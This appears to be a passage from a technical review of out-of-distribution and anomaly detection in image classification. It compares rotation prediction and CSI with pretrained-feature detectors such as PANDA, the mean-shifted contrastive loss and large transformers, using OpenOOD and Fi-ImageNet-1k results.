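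The low classification accuracy suggests that OpenOOD's networks may not represent CSI well. They reached 91.16% on CIFAR-10, well below the 96.1% that Tack and colleagues had reached with labels. The most likely reason is a difference in training, since contrastive learning usually needs many passes through the data. *Open-Set Recognition* found a link between accuracy and detection, so a poorly trained network would probably do worse on both. The results are stronger evidence that CSI is hard to train well than that its approach fails on 100 classes.

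CSI has no ImageNet results because Zhang and colleagues didn't have enough computing power. They trained their ImageNet models on two graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. With the eight views per image and 1,000 training passes that Tack and colleagues used, the network would have to process about 9.6 billion views to train on ImageNet-1K. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether CSI's gains on ImageNet-30 carry over to the full dataset.

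### Late fine-tuning and a combined score

The ImageNet-1K test may underestimate rotation prediction because of how Zhang and colleagues trained the network. For each method, they used the developers' trained network if one existed. Otherwise, they took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet and fine-tuned it with the method for 30 epochs. They almost certainly fine-tuned the network for rotation prediction, since Hendrycks and colleagues had tested that method on nothing larger than ImageNet-30.

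The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, was 0.001 during fine-tuning, while ordinary training on the smaller datasets started at 0.1. With such small steps, the shared layers may have kept most of the features they had learned for classification. The experiment therefore tests adding rotation prediction to a trained classifier, and training on both tasks from the start could give a different result.

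ImageNet-200 is a partial check, because its networks trained for 100 passes at the normal rate. Rotation prediction still lost 1.8 points on near-OOD images, so full training doesn't guarantee a near-OOD gain. However, this was a ResNet-18 trained on 200 classes, and a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 might behave differently.

As in the 2019 experiments, the comparison changes the training and the score together. Scoring the rotation-trained network with MSP would help separate the two effects. If near-OOD detection improved, the rotation term in the score would be the problem, and users could drop it. Otherwise, the training would be the more likely cause.

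AugMix improved near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K by 1.5 points with MSP but by 4.0 points with ASH, so the benefit of a training method can depend heavily on the OOD score it is paired with. A rotation-trained network might also do better with ASH or KNN than with its own score.

### Newer results from 2025 and 2026

Version 1.5 was still the latest release in June 2026, according to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatically generated copy of the project's documentation. The software now supports SSD as well as rotation prediction and CSI, although the main results of the v1.5 paper don't include SSD.

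Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) report newer results for rotation prediction in *BootOOD*. With CIFAR-10, it scores 86.62% on near-OOD images, slightly below the 87.68% they report for MSP, and 94.70% on far-OOD images, compared with 91.00% for MSP. If these results are accurate, they would remove the near-OOD gain even on CIFAR-10.

But the rotation network in that comparison classified only 80.19% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while OpenOOD's reached 95.35%. LogitNorm, a method that trains a classifier with its raw outputs scaled to a fixed length, reached 59.56%, compared with 94.30% in OpenOOD. Something probably went wrong in training these networks, so the near-OOD result is weak evidence against rotation prediction. Its far-OOD advantage of 3.7 points is more notable because the network's accuracy was so poor.

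*RankOOD* describes rotation prediction but leaves it out of its comparison tables, and it still has no ImageNet-200 result for CSI. Rotation prediction, a method from 2019, would have come first in the far-OOD table. Its far-OOD results in OpenOOD average 92.5% over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, while the highest average in *RankOOD*'s table is 91.2% and *RankOOD*'s own method reaches 89.7%. On near-OOD images, which are harder to detect, rotation prediction would average 83.6%, slightly below MSP's 83.9% and further below *RankOOD*'s 85.4%.

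Two studies separate the effects of training more carefully, but they examine other methods. Genç et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compare four common supervised training objectives on the same architecture, using OpenOOD's tests. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applies 21 detection scores to each of 56 versions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its training strategies include data augmentation, adversarial training, and contrastive learning followed by supervised training of the class head. Adding rotation-trained networks to that design would show whether the weak near-OOD results come from the features or from the score.

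## Large pretrained models compared with auxiliary tasks

Rotation prediction, CSI and SSD all learn their features from the normal data, which may amount to a few thousand images or a few dozen. A network pretrained on ImageNet, or on hundreds of millions of images from the web, already has general features. On photographs, these features now give better detectors than an auxiliary task trained from scratch, often without any training on the normal data. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better features and how much from pretraining data that already included the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

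### Nearest neighbours in pretrained features

Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *PANDA*, describe a very simple detector of this kind. It uses a ResNet trained to classify ImageNet, without the last layer, so that the network outputs features instead of class scores. The detector runs every normal training image through the network once and stores the results. For a new image x, it computes the features f(x), finds the k closest stored vectors, and averages their distances:

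a(x) = (1/k) Σ_m ‖f(x) − f(x_m)‖,

where x_m runs over the k nearest training images. With k = 2, which Reiss and colleagues used, an image whose nearest neighbours lie at distances 3, 4 and 9 scores 3.5. There is no training at all, and testing takes one run of the network per image, where CSI takes 40.

On one-class CIFAR-10, this detector scored 92.5%, above the 90.1% of rotation and translation prediction but below CSI's 94.3%. Reiss and Hoshen (2021), in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, then scaled the features to length 1 and got 95.8%, surpassing CSI without further training. *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data* (2021) reports closer results, with an average of 93.8% and a higher score than CSI on five of the ten classes.

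The advantage is largest when normal images are scarce. The table compares the detector, without scaling, with Hendrycks and colleagues' rotation and translation method.

| Dataset | Normal images per class | Rotation and translation | Pretrained features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 30 | 64.4% | 95.3% |
| Flower species | 10 | 65.9% | 94.1% |
| White blood cells | 59 | 57.7% | 87.4% |
| MVTec-AD | 242 | 65.5% | 86.5% |

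Ten photographs are far too few to teach a network what flowers look like, so pretrained features help when training images are scarce. When Reiss and Hoshen cut the CIFAR-10 training set to 200 images, CSI fell to 81.3%, while their method, which starts from pretrained features, reached 96.5%.

The MVTec-AD row understates rotation prediction's performance, because Sohn and colleagues' version for small patches had almost equalled the pretrained features' result. Pretrained features also improve with local scoring. When Reiss and colleagues compared features at each pixel, they located defects with a pixel-level AUROC of 96.2%, against 93.0% for Sohn and colleagues' rotation network.

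### Adapting the features without destroying them

ImageNet features describe a thousand kinds of object, and a detector for one kind might do better with features tuned to it. The obvious way to tune them is Deep SVDD's loss, which pulls the features of normal images towards a centre c:

L = Σ_x ‖f(x) − c‖².

A network can reach a loss of zero by outputting c for every image, including anomalies. Long before that point, training can erase distinctions learned from ImageNet that the detector needs. Deep SVDD guards against this collapse by removing the constant (bias) terms from its network. Reiss and colleagues found that tuning without these terms performs about the same as a simple linear rescaling of the features, with 64.8% against 64.6% on CIFAR-10.

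PANDA keeps the ordinary network and offers three ways to limit the damage. One is to stop training early, after about 2,300 small batches. Another is to save a copy of the network every five passes and pick one for each test image. For each copy, the detector divides the test image's distance from the centre by the training images' average distance, then keeps the largest ratio. Suppose the training average shrinks from 10 to 4 to 0.1 across three copies, while an anomaly's distance shrinks from 12 to 8 to 0.1. The ratios are 1.2, 2.0 and 1.0, so the detector uses the middle copy, saved before the collapse.

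The third safeguard, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered for ImageNet:

L + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)².

Here θ_i* is a weight's pretrained value and θ_i is its current value. F_i is the average squared gradient of the ImageNet loss with respect to that weight, which is large when a small change to the weight would harm ImageNet performance. All three safeguards gave about 96% on CIFAR-10. On cats and dogs, early stopping gave 91.9%, worse than the 96.0% from unmodified pretrained features, while the penalty gave 97.3%. A fixed stopping point is therefore risky without anomalies to check it on.

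Training with a contrastive loss quickly made the features worse, although Reiss and Hoshen had expected it to work even better because CSI had beaten Deep SVDD by a wide margin. The pretrained features of a single class all point in nearly the same direction, so training mainly pushes them apart, which produces the even spread that Sohn and colleagues had warned about.

To fix this, Reiss and Hoshen measure angles from the centre of the normal data. They scale each vector to length 1, subtract the mean c of the scaled pretrained features, and apply SimCLR's loss to the result. Take two normal images at (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1), with c at (0.995, 0). Measured from the origin, the cosine between them is 0.98, so the ordinary loss pushes them apart strongly. They already point in opposite directions from c, so training can focus on matching two views of the same image. The features still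 collapse eventually, though more slowly than PANDA's, so Reiss and Hoshen stop training after 25 passes over the data. Both adapted methods in this table use a large ResNet-152.

| One-class dataset | CSI | Pretrained, no tuning | PANDA | Mean-shifted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 92.5% | 96.2% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 89.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 96.4% |
| CatsVsDogs | 86.3% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
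| Aerial photographs (DIOR) | 78.5% | 93.0% | 94.3% | 97.7% |

The mean-shifted loss reached 98.6% on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained vision transformer, a network that relates patches of an image by self-attention. With a pretrained version of ResNet-18, the small network that CSI uses, it reached 94.8%, half a point above CSI. Much of its lead on CIFAR-10 thus depends on large networks, which didn't help CSI, since it scored 94.3% at all three sizes that Reiss and Hoshen tried. Even with ResNet-18, the mean-shifted loss beat CSI by 4.8 points on the CIFAR-100 superclasses and by 12.1 points on CatsVsDogs.

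Every method did worse when the normal data were more diverse, but the mean-shifted loss outperformed CSI by a wider margin. With nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as the anomaly, CSI scored 79.0%, untuned features 76.2% (80.4% after scaling), and the mean-shifted loss 85.3%.

### Starting rotation prediction from pretrained weights

One might hope to get the best of both by training a rotation network that starts from ImageNet weights. Reiss and colleagues tried this, and the result on CIFAR-10 dropped from 90.1% to 86.6%. The reason is visible in how often the networks recognised a rotation:

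| Starting weights | Normal images | Anomalies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.0% | 51.6% | 42.4 points |
| Pretrained | 92.3% | 61.3% | 31.0 points |

Pretraining makes a network better at the auxiliary task on anomalies, but detection depends on the network doing worse on them. Reiss and colleagues give an example in which deer are the normal class and horses are the anomalies. A network trained only on deer may use the antlers to find the top of the picture, which fails on a horse. A pretrained network can use the sky, which works for both.

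CSI's score also falls, from 94.3% to 89.5%, when it starts from pretrained weights, although its contrastive loss may be part of the reason. At least for rotation prediction, better features lead to worse detectors, the opposite of the usual pattern.

### Pretrained transformers on near-OOD images

CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the anomalies had been a hard pair for rotation features and SSD, and the best published result was about 85%. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes, and trained them further on CIFAR-100 with its labels. Their score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, with one covariance matrix for all classes. (They publish its negative.)

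| Pretrained network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet (BiT, smaller) | 87.0% | 81.7% |
| ResNet (BiT, larger) | 91.6% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| ResNet and transformer combined | 91.7% | 96.2% |

The researchers also tried the task themselves and scored about 96%, roughly the same as the best network. But pretraining alone isn't enough. The smaller ResNet was pretrained on the same data and did worse than the earlier record, and the larger one scored five points below the transformer despite having slightly higher accuracy.

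Using a transformer is also not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues compared transformers with a ResNet-50, all trained only on ImageNet-1K. The transformers were about five percentage points more accurate at classification but had no clear advantage at detecting anomalies. The researchers suspect that most detection scores suit convolutional networks better.

OpenOOD v1.5 also includes two models with much broader training. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with captions and classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and Zhang and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on its features. They compared both models with a supervised network of the same architecture. DINOv2 was better on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. CLIP was clearly better on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues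 tried only two basic detection scores with CLIP, because few scores work with its output.

Fort and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in CLIP. It detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 69.5% when given only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes. Adding the names of the CIFAR-10 classes raised this to 94.7%. CLIP's features could separate the two datasets well, but the detector needed the names of the outlier classes to do so.

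### Had the networks already seen the anomalies?

A dog is an anomaly for a detector whose normal class is horses. But a network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on labelled images of more than a hundred dog breeds. A high AUROC may then show that the network recognises dogs, which is much easier than detecting an unfamiliar class. Sometimes the overlap is almost complete. OpenOOD's SSB-hard set takes its categories from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained with that collection's labels has probably been trained on the same classes that the test treats as unknown. The same concern applies to CLIPN, whose training captions often name the make of a car.

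Several results suggest that overlap with ImageNet doesn't fully explain why pretrained features do well. They did well on aerial photographs and blood cells, which look nothing like most of ImageNet. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (2022) includes a test on ten kinds of animal absent from ImageNet-1K, among them red deer and duck. But the test compares two pretrained models, and the animals still resemble those in ImageNet, so it only partly addresses the objection about overlap.

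Labels in pretraining seem to matter. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer pretrained without labels using DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, and it scored 88.8% on their hardest pair. A transformer pretrained with labels scored 93.1% at about the same classification accuracy. The 4.3-point gap may come from having seen labels for the anomalous classes, or simply from better features. Even the transformer pretrained without labels beat the earlier record of 85%.

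The clearest evidence that pretraining can help detect classes it never covered comes from a study of bacterial DNA. Fort and colleagues used short sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 as the normal data, and classes discovered after 2016 as the anomalies. They hid 15% of the letters in each sequence, trained a transformer to fill them in, and then trained it to recognise the ten known classes. With the Mahalanobis score, the transformer reached an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network, although the change of architecture must account for some of the gain. The pretraining data included unlabelled sequences from other bacteria, discovered between 2011 and 2016, but none from the test classes.

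None of these experiments measured the effect of this overlap directly by removing the test classes from a large image collection and repeating the pretraining. The overlap is an advantage for someone sorting everyday photographs, but it is a problem when a high score on dogs and trucks is used as evidence that a detector will flag a new disease.

### When richer features hide an anomaly

General features are useful, but Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argue in *No Free Lunch* that ever larger models will not eventually detect every anomaly. Their reason is that features irrelevant to an anomaly add noise to the score.

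In their model, a normal input has d independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An anomaly differs only in the first feature, whose mean is Δ. The detector flags an input when the sum of its squared features exceeds d + y√(2d), where y sets how strict it is. For large d, the share of anomalies flagged exceeds the share of normal inputs flagged by only about

Δ² e^(−y²/2) / (2√(πd)).

The advantage over guessing therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With Δ = 3 and a threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs, a detector that uses only the relevant feature catches about 85% of anomalies. Adding 99 irrelevant features lowers this to about 16%, and adding 9,999 lowers it to less than 6%.

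Reiss and colleagues tested whether real features behave this way by defining normal images by a single attribute, such as one facial expression. They scored test images by nearest neighbours, then used labelled anomalies to train a linear classifier on the same features, to find out how much information the features contained.

| What makes an image anomalous | CSI, neighbours | CSI, classifier | DINO, neighbours | DINO, classifier |
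|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of car | 91.7% | 86.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Height of the camera | 69.8% | 88.2% | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| Facial expression | 53.8% | 66.0% | 60.0% | 89.2% |
| Style of beard | 50.8% | 87.8% | 60.6% | 94.2% |

DINO's features contain a good deal of information about expressions, but the distances between features mostly reflect other things, such as whose face it is. CSI's features contain much less information about expressions. This fits Yang and colleagues' theory of label blindness, in which a network fails to learn what its task doesn't need, though CSI's 66.0% is still better than chance.

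The experiments support the claim that features can contain information a distance score doesn't detect. They don't show that detection gets worse as models improve, since DINO beats CSI in every row with nearest-neighbour scoring. The paper's direct example of a decline uses a small table of medical measurements, where accuracy at detecting diabetes rose as the detector used up to four measurements and fell when it used all eight. Pretrained features don't always score highest, however. When all camera heights but one were normal, CSI scored 67.6% and the three pretrained methods scored between 51.8% and 59.2%.

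Training the network with labels for the relevant attribute improved detection. When the normal data included several facial expressions, a classifier trained to distinguish them scored 70.8% at detecting a new expression, compared with 54.8% for the best method without labels. A classifier trained to distinguish people instead scored 55.3%. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) concludes that no single set of features suits every anomaly, and that designers need some knowledge of what might go wrong. Choosing rotation prediction or CutPaste as the auxiliary task was a way to use such knowledge.

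### Fi-ImageNet-1k and the leading detectors in 2026

One-class CIFAR-10 has not been a useful benchmark for some time. Hoshen noted in 2023 that the best results had risen from about 65% to nearly 99% in five years. ImageNet-1K leaves more room for improvement, as a test from September 2026 shows.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, looked for anomalies within ImageNet-1K. Annotators had recently rechecked its 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined each one and kept 655 that clearly show something else, such as a Denison barb, a small striped fish labeled as an electric ray in ImageNet. The anomalies come from the same source as the normal images, and people had already mistaken each one for a known class.

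The group combined eight classifiers with 21 detection scores. FPR95 here is the share of anomalies that a detector accepts as normal when it accepts 95% of normal images. The table gives the best results for EVA-02, a large transformer pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images and then trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K.

| Anomalies | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 98.8% | 5.8% |
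| NINCO | 96.7% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | 92.7% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 84.2% | 65.0% |

EVA-02 averages 94.7% on OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, while the ResNet-50 with rotation prediction averaged 76.5%. The comparison favors EVA-02 because it has twelve times as many weights, it has probably trained on SSB-hard's classes, and its figures use the best score for each test set. Even so, the 18-point gap is far larger than any gain from rotation prediction on ImageNet.

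Fi-ImageNet-1k is much harder. The lowest FPR95 for any classifier was 64.4%, from DINOv3, a 6.7-billion-weight successor to DINOv2. DINOv3 has more than 200 times as many weights as an ordinary ResNet-50, whose FPR95 was about 16 points higher, at 80.2%.

Models like CLIP did better once they had names for possible anomalies. Write s(x, t) for the similarity between image x and name t. The anomaly score is the share of the total similarity that falls on names outside the known classes:

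a(x) = Σ_new e^(s(x,t)/τ) / [Σ_known e^(s(x,t)/τ) + Σ_new e^(s(x,t)/τ)],

with τ = 0.01. (The published score is 1 minus this.) Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model list 20 close relatives of each known class, about 19,600 names in all. With these names, the best model's FPR95 fell from 71.8% to 51.3%. With the true names of the anomalies it fell to 6.0%. The features can evidently tell a barb from a ray, and what the detector lacks is the idea of looking for a barb.

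All 21 scores are computed from an already trained classifier, so the benchmark doesn't test whether adding rotation prediction would help. The strongest systems still use self-supervised tasks, but the tasks have shifted to pretraining. EVA-02 and DINOv3 both learned from such tasks on huge general collections, before anyone had chosen the normal data. Some methods also train on the normal images, using tasks other than rotation prediction. The mean-shifted loss uses a contrastive task, and Dinomaly2, the leading defect detector from 2025, learns to reconstruct pretrained features.

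### Medical images, sensors and other data

Results are mixed on medical images, where features learned from photographs would be expected to fail. On white blood cells, pretrained features scored 87.4% and rotation prediction only 57.7%. However, rotation was a poor choice of task because a cell has no natural orientation, and even a one-class SVM did better, at 75.4%.

Pretrained features have more trouble with subtle differences than with unfamiliar subject matter. *Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection* (2021) applied the mean-shifted loss to video of children's ears and found that the features of normal and abnormal images stayed close together even after training. Yang, Kar and colleagues found that classifiers trained with labels beat pretrained features on held-out classes, which supports training on the specialised images themselves, though with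 labels rather than rotation prediction.

Suitable pretrained models may be hard to find for sensor readings and tables. In the PANDA paper, Reiss and colleagues acknowledged that general feature extractors didn't exist for every kind of data. They thought existing ones would probably work for time series and audio, but tested only images. Methods such as NeuTraL AD learn a task from the normal data alone, so the case for using them is much stronger where no suitable pretrained model exists than it is for photographs.

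Work on proteins suggests how that could change. Hoshen describes a detector that passes each protein through a model pretrained on a vast collection of proteins, then measures its distance to the nearest human proteins. It detected virus proteins with an AUROC of 98.7%. The pretraining collection probably included viruses, so the contamination objection applies here too. But the same method worked for photographs, and once a general protein model existed, the detector needed no auxiliary task on the human proteins.
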